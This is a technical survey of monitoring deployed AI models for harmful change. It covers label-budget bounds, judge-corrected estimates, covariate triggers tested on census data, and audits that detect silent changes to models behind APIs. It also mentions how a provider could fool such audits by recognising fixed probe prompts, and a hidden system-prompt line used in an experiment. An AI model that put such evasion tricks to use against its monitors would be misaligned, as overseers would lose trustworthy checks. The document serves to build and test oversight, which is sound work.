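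Keeping the average error below ε in the worst case requires labelling a share of items that grows roughly as Δ/ε³, so halving the tolerated error takes about eight times as many labels. An operator who only needs to know whether accuracy is above a fixed limit often needs fewer labels, because MLDemon can pause labelling for longer when its estimate is far from the limit. If accuracy drifts up and down at random, the share of items that need labels falls to roughly Δ/ε².

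They tested the three methods on spam emails, Australian weather forecasts and face recognition as more people began wearing masks. The streams had 7,300 to 45,000 items, and every method requested labels in batches of 35. To reach the stricter of two error targets, periodic sampling labelled 7.1% of the emails, 7.4% of the forecasts and 1.3% of the faces. MLDemon needed up to 40% fewer labels than periodic sampling and in some cases about a third fewer than request-and-reverify. On the weather data, the anomaly signal predicted accuracy too poorly to be useful, and MLDemon needed as many labels as periodic sampling. On the faces, request-and-reverify missed the slow early decline in accuracy and requested labels only near the end, when mask-wearing rose sharply.

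Ginart and colleagues defend the gradual-drift assumption by noting that many systems handle hundreds or thousands of requests an hour, while many real drifts take days or weeks. The assumption is reasonable for changes in users but not for updates by the developer, because a new system prompt can double the violation rate from one conversation to the next. To cover such a jump, Δ would have to be about 300,000 times as large as for the same rise spread over a month, which would make the guarantee worthless. MLDemon can run without the assumption, but an operator should also label a batch of outputs after every known update.

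The batches, which worked for models with initial accuracies of 38% to 92%, would also have to be larger. At a 1% violation rate, 70% of batches of 35 would contain no violations, and if the rate doubled to 2%, 49% would still contain none.

### Changes in one region of the inputs

A severe change in one area may barely change the average. Suppose 1% of the illustrative service's conversations are about a certain medicine, and the violation rate among them jumps from 1% to 50%. The overall rate rises only to about 1.5%. A random sample of 100 conversations a day would include about one about the medicine, so experts would find one extra violation about every two days. If the operator knew to check conversations about the medicine and used half the labels on them, experts would find about 25 violations a day.

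Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, designed a method called PASS to find such regions. It monitors a model that predicts a number, and its labels are the true values. At each step, PASS divides the labels between two tasks:

- **Following up errors.** PASS picks earlier labelled points with a probability proportional to the square of the model's error there, then requests labels for new points close to them.
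- **Revisiting neglected areas.** PASS divides the range of inputs into cells and proposes cells at random. The longer a cell has gone without a label, the more likely PASS is to accept it.

Pyeon and colleagues recommend spending 20% to 50% of the labels on neglected areas. Two control charts then track the largest errors and the spread of errors, giving more weight to recent steps.

Pyeon and colleagues simulated sudden changes that affected 1% of the input space, in functions of two to eight variables, with 20 labels per step. The charts had an average run length of 200 steps. In an example with two variables and a change at step 30, the labels were clustering around the affected region by step 38, about when the charts typically raised an alarm. They report that PASS detected local drift better with fewer labels, and they also applied it to UK electricity prices.

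Random revisits eventually reach every cell, but they can take a long time. Eight variables with four divisions each give 65,536 cells, so covering them all once at ten exploratory labels per step would take more than 6,500 steps. Conversations have no natural grid. An operator could instead group them by topic, give every topic a turn, and follow up a violation by testing variants of the prompt that caused it. Labels from these follow-ups would overstate the violation rate, so the alarm threshold would have to account for how the operator chose them.

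A company may instead want to ignore a decline that affects only a few clients. Beytur (2026), in *Offloading and Managing Change in Cloud-Assisted Machine Learning Systems*, studies when to raise an alarm if feedback from each client is costly and only a decline across a substantial share of clients matters. One of Beytur's two CUSUM-based rules tracks individual clients, and the other tracks the whole population. Which works better depends on the number of clients and on how large and widespread the decline is.

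### Correcting a cheap judge with a few labels

The methods so far use cheap signals to choose outputs for the oracle. Prediction-powered inference uses them in the estimate itself. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) credits Angelopoulos and colleagues with introducing it in 2023. A cheap judge scores a large number of outputs, and a small random sample with labels shows how far the judge is off. If f is the judge's verdict, y the oracle's label, N the number of unlabelled outputs and n the number of labelled ones, then

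estimate = (η/N) · Σ f(unlabelled) + (1/n) · Σ [y − η · f(labelled)]

The setting η controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. At η = 0, the estimate is the ordinary average of the labels. The judge's bias cancels on average for any η, because the judge's scores enter the formula once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

Suppose the judge flags 1.0% of the service's unlabelled outputs over ten days. Experts label 1,000 others, chosen at random, and find 12 violations. The judge flagged 13 of the same 1,000. With η = 1, the estimate is

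1.0% + (12 − 13)/1,000 = 0.9%

The labels alone would have given an estimate of 1.2%. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because the labelled sample happened to contain a larger share of flagged outputs, and so probably of violations, than the traffic as a whole.

The gain depends heavily on the judge. If the judge catches 80% of violations and 80% of its flags are right, 1,000 labels are worth about 2,400. The judge in the earlier table also catches 80% of violations, but it flags 5% of traffic, and only 16% of its flags are right. With that judge, 1,000 labels are worth about 230 at η = 1 and about 1,130 at the best setting, η ≈ 0.16, so the 30/70 split gains far more than the correction does.

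*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses this estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful change. At each step, the monitor receives one labelled item and 15 unlabelled ones, and it sets η from recent data. It limits false alarms without assuming anything about the judge's quality, as long as some true labels keep arriving.

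In one experiment, Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, was monitored on questions that became harder at step 200. Its average risk passed the allowed level at step 280. The test raised an alarm at about step 530 with labels alone, at about 509 when a weak judge, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, was added, and at about 450 when GPT-4.1 was added. GPT-4.1 therefore cut the delay after step 280 by roughly a third compared with labels alone. In an image experiment, the risk passed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with predictions and about 800 without them, while a method that used no labels never raised one. In most of these experiments, the permitted chance of ever raising a false alarm was 25%, which would be high for a monitor that triggers a $450,000 audit.

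Using a judge's predictions can also delay an alarm. A single label is either 0 or 1, but the corrected estimate can lie anywhere from −η to 1 + η, and the test has to allow for that wider range. Zhang and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the delay that includes this effect. For the illustrative service, with a violation rate of 2% against a limit of 1%, the formula shows that the 80% judge barely shortens the delay at η = 1, even though that judge cuts the variance by about 60%. At η = 0.5, the delay falls by about a fifth.

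### Whether uncertainty improves the estimate

Prediction-powered inference can also choose its labels by uncertainty. In Zrnic and Candès's 2024 version, each output has its own chance π of being labelled, and the correction for a labelled output is (y − f)/π. The ideal π is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on outputs of that kind. This size isn't known in advance, so Zrnic and Candès estimate it from past data or the model's uncertainty. If the estimate is near zero where the true error is large, dividing by π makes the result extremely noisy. They guard against this by mixing their rule equally with a uniform rate.

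In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran the method on a voter survey, using different mixtures of the uncertainty-based rule and a uniform rate. The uniform rate alone gave slightly narrower confidence intervals than the half-and-half mixture. On politeness ratings, wine reviews and an artificial dataset, the uncertainty-based rule and a nearly constant rate gave intervals of similar width.

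Sfyraki and Wang also proved that, under a standard online-learning method, a rule that can use everything learned from past outputs but can't look at the current one converges to a constant labelling rate, the highest the budget allows. The variance of the correction is proportional to 1/π, where π is the chance of labelling an output, so varying that chance raises the average variance for the same budget. For example, alternating between 0.5% and 1.5% uses as many labels on average as a steady 1%, but raises the variance by a third.

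The theorem doesn't cover uncertainty sampling, which looks at the current output, so the evidence against it comes only from the four datasets. Violations may behave differently from survey answers or wine ratings because they are rare and a judge can often locate most of them. In the earlier table, the 30/70 split has less than half the variance of the split that follows the traffic. But that calculation assumes the operator knows the violation rate in both groups, and those rates may no longer hold after the service changes. The 18/82 split, about halfway between the two, keeps most of the gain and puts more labels on outputs that the judge passes.

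DE-CuSum also decides whether to label an output before looking at it, yet it beats labelling at a constant rate. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Sfyraki and Wang estimate the average of a distribution that never changes, and they cap the probability of labelling each output. Banerjee and Veeravalli look for a change, and their detector may label every output once earlier labels suggest one. Even the best choice of labels leaves some detection delay that only a larger budget could remove. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) analyses this trade-off.

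## How much delay does a small labelling budget force?

Yanze Cao's *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* proves a minimum delay for any monitor that chooses what to label using only the labels it has already bought. Leaving out smaller terms, the minimum number of conversations between a harmful change and the alarm is

log A / h(r) + 1/b

Here b is the query budget, r is the violation rate after the change, A sets how rare false alarms must be, and h(r) is the average evidence in one label. The first term would remain even with an unlimited budget. The second is the extra delay caused by a small budget.

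### The model and its budget

The operator sees every conversation and can buy a label for any of them. The service counts as safe while its violation rate is at or below τ, a limit the operator sets (called ε in the betting tests). The inputs may change in any way, so an influx of new customers does not by itself justify an alarm. A harmful change raises the violation rate to some r above τ and keeps it there.

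The evidence in a label is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the CUSUM delay formula, with τ in place of the old rate:

h(r) = r log(r/τ) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − τ))

Detecting a given rise therefore takes more labels when the limit τ is higher. For a rise to 2%, setting τ at 1.5% instead of 1% cuts h from 0.0039 to 0.00077, so detection takes about five times as many labels.

While the service is safe, the chance of an alarm within the first m conversations must be at most m/A, for every m. An e-detector with threshold A meets this condition.

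The budget limits the expected number of labels in the first K conversations to bK plus a fixed allowance. Cao calculates that expectation for safe traffic of the kind the operator used to set up the monitor. Once the traffic changes, the limit no longer applies, and the monitor may label everything.

### Why waiting and evidence add up

The argument has four steps:

1. A rule that buys about bK labels in K conversations leaves gaps of about 1/b conversations between labels. At b = 1%, a rule that labels every hundredth conversation leaves 99 unlabelled each time.
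2. Lorden's criterion judges a detector by its worst case, so suppose the change comes just after a label. Until the next label, the rule has exactly the information it would have had if nothing had changed. It can raise an alarm in the gap only as often as it would in a safe service, which the false-alarm condition makes very rare.
3. Evidence starts with the next label. From then on, each conversation adds at most h(r) on average, even if the rule labels all of them, and a reliable alarm needs about log A.
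4. The wait produced no evidence, so it can't shorten the third step.

Cao averages the wait and the evidence over the same possible times of change, because adding two worst cases would be a mistake if they came from different histories. Most of the weight is on times just after a label. If the change were equally likely at any time, the average wait under a rule that labels every hundredth conversation would be 49.5 conversations instead of 99. An earlier theorem in the paper has this weaker waiting term, 1/(2b).

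The proof needs a limit on early false alarms, and a long average run length isn't enough. Cao shows this with a deliberately useless monitor. In each run, with probability b, it labels every conversation and uses the very high threshold A/b. Otherwise it labels nothing and raises an alarm at the first conversation. At b = 1% and A = 10,000, 99% of runs end in an immediate false alarm, but the other 1% last so long that the average run length is at least 10,000. The monitor also keeps to the label budget and avoids the 1/b wait. An operator who buys a monitor because of its average run length should also ask how often it gives a false alarm in the first month.

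### Constant labelling and bursts

In the illustrative service, with τ at 1% and A = 10,000, detecting the doubled rate takes 2,350 labels, as in the CUSUM formula. At best, these labels come from consecutive conversations, and the wait adds another 100. The total is about 2,450 conversations, or less than six hours of traffic.

Collecting those labels at a constant 1% takes about 235,000 conversations, or 24 days. Nearly all of the difference comes from being allowed to label every conversation after the change. The unavoidable wait for the next label is about 14 minutes. It would be as long as the evidence term only if the budget fell to about 0.04%, or four labels a day.

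These figures are only a rough illustration. Cao proves the full 1/b term when A is at least 1/b⁵, which is 10 billion at a 1% budget, and half that term when A is at least 1 million. The theorem also allows an error term, which could easily exceed 100 conversations when each label provides so little evidence. And A = 10,000 is a weak guarantee here, because A counts conversations and the service handles 10,000 a day. Limiting the chance of a false alarm to 5% over a year would require A = 73 million, which would roughly double the two delays, to about 4,700 and 463,000 conversations.

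Nobody knows whether a rule based only on past labels can reach the bound. Existing rules are much slower because they usually wait many times rather than once. Banerjee and Veeravalli's DE-CuSum takes about three days to detect the doubling in the illustrative service, since each spot check has only a 2% chance of finding a violation and about half of the labelling bursts that follow a violation end without an alarm. In Cao's simulations, the fastest label-only rule added 33 to 39 times 1/b to the delay of labelling everything.

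### Who could label the burst?

The burst in the illustrative service needs about 2,350 labels in under six hours, from experts who normally label 100 a day. As a rough guide, *F-Actor* (2026), a paper on spoken-dialogue models, reports that raters took about 56 minutes to score 60 short dialogues for coherence and faithfulness to a given story. At that pace, the burst would take 37 hours of work, so seven people would have to start at once and work without a break. Expert judgements about safety may well take longer.

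Careful labelling also uses several people per item. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset, has at least three human annotations for each conversation. At that rate, the burst would take 110 hours of work and about 20 reviewers. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, 18 annotators checked 3,000 outputs, slightly more work than the burst. A research project can recruit such a team for a planned study, but few operators could keep one on call for an alarm that might come at any hour.

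If the oracle can't keep up, the delay depends mostly on how many labels it can supply after the change:

| Labels available per day after the change | Conversations until the alarm | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 235,000 | 24 days |
| 500 | 47,000 | 4.7 days |
| 2,000 | 12,000 | 1.2 days |
| 10,000 (every conversation) | 2,450 | 5.9 hours |

This table uses the same approximation as before and assumes that the monitor switches to its maximum rate as soon as it can. It suggests that an operator would gain more from having extra reviewers available at short notice than from a better rule for allocating 100 labels a day.

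A strong judge model could label the whole burst, but its verdicts would sometimes differ from the experts'. In *IndicSafe*, GPT-4o's safety judgements agreed with human judgements at an average Cohen's κ of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. An operator who uses a judge for bursts should set the monitor's limit using that judge's labels, so that switching from experts to the judge doesn't look like a change in the model.

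### Letting the inputs start a burst

A rule that also watches the inputs can avoid waiting for its next label. Cao's covariate trigger (a covariate is anything the operator can see without buying a label) works in blocks of consecutive items:

1. Average the input features over a block and measure how far that average is from its normal value.
2. If the distance passes a threshold, label every item in the next block. The operator sets the threshold so that a share b of blocks would pass it by chance in normal traffic.
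3. Feed those labels to the detector, which raises an alarm only if they show a violation rate above τ.

Cao proves that when a harmful change also shifts the mean of normally distributed inputs by a fixed amount, the trigger's delay is log A/h(r) plus a much smaller term. When the budget is small enough for waiting to matter, this delay is shorter than that of any label-only rule by at least about 1/b conversations.

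Chance triggers also create bursts of labelling work. The income experiment described below used blocks of 342 items at the 1% budget. With blocks that size, the illustrative service would trigger by chance about every three and a half days, and each time it would need 342 labels within 49 minutes.

If the inputs don't change, monitoring them can't help, and Cao's lower bound applies to every rule. The hybrid rule therefore splits its budget between the covariate trigger and a label-only rule similar to DE-CuSum. It labels an item when either one selects it, and all the labels go to one detector. The label-only rule keeps its own score and its own pauses, so the trigger's selections can't affect its budget.

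### Tests on census data

Cao tested the rules on two prediction tasks that Ding, Hardt and colleagues built from US census surveys in *Retiring Adult* (2021). One is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the other is to predict whether their commute takes longer than 20 minutes. Ding and colleagues had found that a model trained in one state can be more or less accurate in another.

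Cao trained one classifier per task on data from California, then switched the stream of records to another state. Each label showed whether the prediction was wrong. The trigger monitored five summary features and an estimate of the classifier's chance of error.

The income task shows why a shift in inputs alone can't justify an alarm. Measured against California, the input shift was similar for Washington, DC (0.76) and South Dakota (0.68). But the classifier's error rate, 17.1% in California, fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota, well above the limit of 20.1%.

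Each test had 500 runs with A = 1 million, and each run continued for 200,000 records after the change. The table gives the average number of records until an alarm in one harmful state for each task. A run without an alarm counts as 200,000, so some averages for constant sampling are too low, and the table shows them as minimums.

| Task, state and budget | Covariate trigger | Best label-only rule | Constant random sampling |
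|---|---|---|---|
| Income, South Dakota, 1% | 1,156 | 3,972 | 83,000 |
| Income, South Dakota, 0.5% | 1,225 | 7,010 | At least 155,000 |
| Income, South Dakota, 0.2% | 1,293 | 16,255 | At least 195,000 |
| Commute, Nebraska, 1% | 838 | 3,715 | 77,000 |
| Commute, Nebraska, 0.5% | 847 | 6,420 | At least 142,000 |
| Commute, Nebraska, 0.2% | 858 | 16,682 | At least 193,000 |

With every record labelled, the delay was 878 records in South Dakota and 803 in Nebraska, so the trigger came close to the best possible delay. Across six harmful states and all three budgets, the trigger was 3.4 to 19.5 times as fast as the best of three label-only rules. This comparison favours the label-only rules, because Cao calibrated them with California's exact error rate and picked the fastest of the three after seeing the results.

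In South Dakota at a 1% budget, constant sampling took about 21 times as long to detect the change as the best label-only rule, which labels in bursts. The approximation log A/(b · h) predicts a delay of 82,000 records for constant sampling there, close to the measured 83,000.

### Changes the trigger missed

In another test, the stream stayed in California and Cao randomly flipped some of the labels, which raised the error rate above the limit without changing the inputs. The table shows how many of the 500 runs ended without an alarm:

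| Task and budget | Covariate trigger | Label-only rule | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 1% | 153 | 0 | 0 |
| Income, 0.5% | 316 | 0 | 0 |
| Income, 0.2% | 458 | 0 | 4 |
| Commute, 1% | 411 | 0 | 0 |
| Commute, 0.5% | 493 | 0 | 0 |
| Commute, 0.2% | 500 | 2 | 49 |

When the inputs don't change, the trigger starts a burst only by chance, so it collects labels at about the constant rate b. On the commute task at a 0.2% budget, it would have needed about 1.27 million records to gather enough evidence, and it missed every change. The hybrid caught most of these changes but took roughly twice as long as a label-only rule with the whole budget. On the harmful changes of state, where the inputs did shift, the hybrid's average delay was within about 2.5% of the trigger's. Splitting the budget is therefore a sensible precaution if the operator doesn't know which kind of change to expect.

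A trigger based only on users' requests could likewise miss a developer's update to a language model. The operator can see the model's replies without using the labelling budget, and could add them, or a small judge's scores, to the features that the trigger monitors. This would help only if the harmful change also changed those features.

### Harmless shifts that use up the labels

When the stream moved from California to DC, where the income classifier made fewer errors, the trigger requested between 99.79% and 99.87% of all labels. On the commute task, a harmless move to Alaska led both the trigger and the hybrid to request about 99.98%. None of the rules raised a false alarm in Alaska, so the detector worked as intended, but the trigger and the hybrid requested nearly 200,000 labels per run to show that nothing was wrong. In the illustrative service, a surge in homework questions at the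 start of term could raise the number of labels requested from 100 a day to 10,000 and keep it there.

Cao also tried a version that resets itself. Once it has at least 2,000 labels from a burst and strong evidence that the error rate is below the limit, it treats the new inputs as normal. In DC, this cut the total to between about 3,500 and 4,300 labels per run, with no false alarms and without slowing detection of the harmful changes tested. Cao tested the reset only on the income task. Without the reset, an operator would need a hard cap on labels, which Cao's delay guarantee for the trigger doesn't cover.

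### How far the results apply

Cao tested classifiers on census records, not a language model. The classifiers made errors on 17% and 31% of records before the change and on 25% to 44% in the harmful states, whereas the illustrative service has violations in only 1% or 2% of conversations. Each census record has a few well-defined features, but conversations would first have to be turned into numbers that reflect the changes that matter. The labels were also correct and available immediately. With slower labels, a rule that uses the last result to decide whether to continue a burst would have to be paused or run on a guessed result.

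The theory of the trigger covers sudden shifts of a fixed size, and Cao leaves open the case of weak or delayed shifts in the inputs. The tests were also skewed towards large rises in error, because Cao chose states where the classifier's error was clearly above the limit. A planned third task, on public health insurance, never reached the detection stage, partly because no state met that criterion.

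Small rises in the error rate were much harder to detect. In one test with unchanged inputs and a 0.5% budget, the income classifier's error rate rose to 21.0%, just above the 20.1% limit. The original label-only rule missed the change in 472 of 500 runs, even with a million records after the change. This was partly because rounding in the rule's score made the score tend to fall at that error rate. A corrected version caught the change in every run but took about 104,000 records on average, or more than ten days of traffic at 10,000 records a day.

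## Can a few cheap queries show that a model behind an API has changed?

Most of the detectors described so far need an oracle's labels on real traffic. Regulators, researchers and customers usually have API access but neither the labels nor the traffic. They can still send the service the same prompts every day and test whether the replies have changed. This needs no oracle because nobody has to judge whether a reply is good or bad. Such tests address Abraham and Bucknall's concern that, after a silent update, customers may no longer be using the model described in the developer's compliance documents.

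### From benchmark scores to comparing replies

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. When the task was to determine whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Critics objected that these tests measured the format of the answers as well as ability, and the paper's own figures support them. In June, GPT-4 called nearly all of the 1,000 numbers composite, which gave it a score of about 50% because half of them were prime. Its average reply had shrunk from 638 characters to 4 because it no longer followed the prompt's instruction to reason step by step. Without that instruction, its score fell only from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June, so about three quarters of the original fall came from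 GPT-4 not following the instruction. The coding task had a similar weakness, since an answer counted as correct only if the code ran exactly as delivered, and extra formatting could stop it from running.

OpenAI had also released the two versions as separate, dated snapshots, so the comparison did not involve a silent change. Detecting a silent change requires a test that can run often and doesn't depend on how a benchmark scores the model's answers.

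Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, test only whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution. One set comes from the API. The other comes from a trusted copy of the model, or from the same API at an earlier date. The similarity of two replies to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). The test then computes

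distance = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets come from the same model, replies are as similar across the sets as within them, so the distance is close to zero.

Gao and colleagues used 25 openings of Wikipedia passages as prompts and collected an average of ten continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantisation and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in a model's text). It detected the mildest quantisation much less often. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) that served Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1. Some of these endpoints' outputs differed more from those of Meta's published weights than a different model's outputs would have.

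The test can use any similarity measure. Gao and colleagues point out that if the measure records only whether each answer is correct, the test detects only changes in accuracy, but it loses power because it ignores every other difference between the replies.

### One token and its log-probabilities

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, get by with a single token of output. A language model gives every possible next token a probability before it picks one, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest 5 to 20 of these probabilities. One reply then contains several precise numbers as well as a token. The method works as follows:

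1. Send the prompt "x" and request one token of output with its log-probabilities. Repeat this N times, because server load and differences in hardware make the numbers fluctuate.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. Average each token's log-probability within each set, and compute the statistic S below.
4. Pool the replies, split them at random into two new sets many times, and recompute S each time. If few of the random splits give an S as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

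S = (1/n) · Σ |average log-probability of token i before − average after|, summed over the n tokens seen

Suppose the replies contain two tokens, whose averages move from −0.1 to −0.3 and from −2.4 to −1.8. The differences are 0.2 and 0.6, so S is 0.4.

A prompt of one arbitrary letter is enough to detect a change because fine-tuning and quantisation typically alter all of a model's weights, which affects the reply to almost any prompt. Longer prompts, of up to 33 tokens, improved detection by only about one percentage point.

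To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. They fine-tuned some on ordinary conversations, added random noise to the weights of others, and set some weights to zero in the rest. They compared their method, log-probability tracking, with Model Equality Testing and a benchmark of 100 algebra questions. The score is the chance that an altered model produces a larger test statistic than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, the algebra benchmark 0.878 and Model Equality Testing 0.670.

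The first two scores are close, and their uncertainty ranges overlap, but the new method detects smaller changes and costs less. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, whereas the benchmark needed one in 16 to be removed and Model Equality Testing needed half. It also detected a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, sending "x" once an hour costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the 25 prompts of Model Equality Testing and $332 for the 100 algebra questions. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

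All three methods did poorly at detecting LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. In one small model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. It took 256 LoRA steps to move them as far as one ordinary step.

### The field study of 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would give about 440 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed, so they used a much stricter rule. It compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Unlike an e-process, this rule has no proven false-alarm rate.

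They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, about one every 14 months per endpoint. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A hosted open-weight model can still change because each host chooses its own numerical precision, software and hardware. Most of the monitored endpoints also served open-weight models. The endpoints of xAI, OpenAI and Azure accounted for about a quarter of the observation time and three of the 37 changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

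In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about the changes suspected by then, and none confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody can tell how many of the 37 suspected changes were real or what they consisted of. In one case, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the service splits text into tokens.

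Comparing each day with the day before might also miss a series of small changes, even if they take the model far from the version that passed its audit. An auditor should therefore save log-probabilities on the day of the audit and compare later ones with those as well.

The method depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token queries impossible there. A provider that wanted to hide changes could also recognise the prompt "x" and return stored values.

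### Prompts with two equally likely answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that removes the need for log-probabilities. B3IT uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie or nearly tie as the model's first choice. It sends them with the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, at its lowest setting.

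A model gives each token a score, called a logit. If the two leading tokens differ by a gap g at temperature T, and the rest are far behind, the model picks the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

At temperature T = 0.01, two tied tokens each appear half the time. If a tiny update raises the first token's lead from 0 to 0.05, that token appears 99.3% of the time, and a few replies are enough to show the difference. If the first token already led by 1, the same update would raise its lead to 1.05. The model would pick that token practically every time before and after the update, so no realistic number of replies would reveal the change.

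Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a small change to the weights in the direction h, the ease of detecting it depends on

signal-to-noise ratio² = (1/T²) · hᵀJᵀΣJh

Here J describes how strongly the weights affect the logits, and Σ describes how the model's choices vary from reply to reply. As T falls, 1/T² grows, but if one token leads, Σ shrinks towards zero much faster, so the ratio falls to zero. If tokens tie for the lead, Σ doesn't vanish, and the ratio grows without limit for almost every direction h. The proof doesn't require knowing the weights, so an outsider can use the result.

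Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and small fluctuations on the server make them common enough to find by trial:

1. Send many one-token prompts three times each, and keep those that get more than one answer. A two-way tie shows up in three tries 75% of the time.
2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each, and record how often each answer appears.
3. At each later check, send the five prompts three times each and measure how far the shares of the answers have moved from the recorded ones, averaged over the prompts.

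The averaging matters because a prompt with a two-way tie gives the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. If an auditor raised an alarm whenever any of the five prompts returned only one of its two answers, about 76% of checks on an unchanged model would give a false alarm.

On altered versions of nine small open models, B3IT scored 0.9 overall and 0.87 for detecting a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best competing text-only method, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, scored 0.88 and would cost $67 a year.

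Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input for 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints. The search failed for two models because their provider hid their reasoning, and with it the first output token. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes: on 29 January 2026, the provider redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model. Two of the others may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model. This is better confirmation than the 189-endpoint study obtained, but it covers an announced replacement of the whole model, a far larger change than one step of fine-tuning.

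After a change, the old border inputs may no longer produce ties, so the auditor may have to search for new ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that avoids this search by sending a fixed set of prompts to every endpoint. It accumulates evidence with e-values, the building blocks of e-processes, so an auditor can check the evidence at any time.

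### Changes that reach only some requests

A provider may move traffic to a new version gradually, or a fault may affect only some servers. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded as many as 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. A check with 15 short replies would probably miss a fault of that size, because on a prompt with two equally likely replies, such a fault would shift the split from 50:50 to at most 58:42.

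Larger samples can reveal a switch that affects a smaller share of responses. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write thousands of short reviews, news stories and tweets, then measured features such as length, sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, as KSWIN does, to compare each feature's distribution in two collections of texts. To imitate a gradual switch, they mixed texts from two OpenAI models in different proportions. With 11,000 texts per collection, word count alone revealed a three-percentage-point difference in the mixture in 97% of comparisons, but never a two-point difference. With 22,000 texts per collection, it revealed a two-point difference in 84% of comparisons.

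Dima and colleagues also tested a hidden change to the system prompt. They had Llama 3 write 3,000 book reviews, then added a line calling it the "darkest and saddest" model ever, along with an instruction to ignore that line. Individual reviews looked normal, but average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. A matching line that called it the "brightest and happiest" model also lowered sentiment, to 0.48. The test detected both changes, but an auditor could not have told from the drop in sentiment which line was added.

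The OpenAI models in these experiments were already obsolete. The method is also expensive by comparison. At GPT-4.1's output price, one collection of texts would cost roughly $14 to $75, depending on its size and the length of the texts.

### Testing resellers

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes replacing one model with another from variation within a service that the provider considers the same model. Replacement is a particular concern with relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models and could save money by substituting a cheaper one. *KBF* (2026) notes that comparing a relay with its own past works poorly because relays change suppliers and settings too often to have a stable history.

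Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, instead compare the relay with a trusted source, such as the developer's own API. Their test, published in October 2026, asks the model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have consistent preferences in such choices, and the preferences differ from model to model. The auditor sends five of these prompts 50 times each and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from the trusted source. A chi-squared test gives a p-value for each prompt, and the test combines the five p-values into

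T = average of tan[π(½ − p)]

A single small p-value dominates this average. If one prompt has p = 0.0001 and the other four have p-values near 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.0005. So one revealing prompt is enough to detect a change, even if the other four show no difference between the two models.

Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another, including pairs from the same family. For the four claimed models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of these models costs between $0.003 and $0.048, plus a one-off $0.06 to $0.96 for the trusted answers. In simulations where a relay used the wrong model for half its requests, the test estimated that share with a typical error of about six percentage points.

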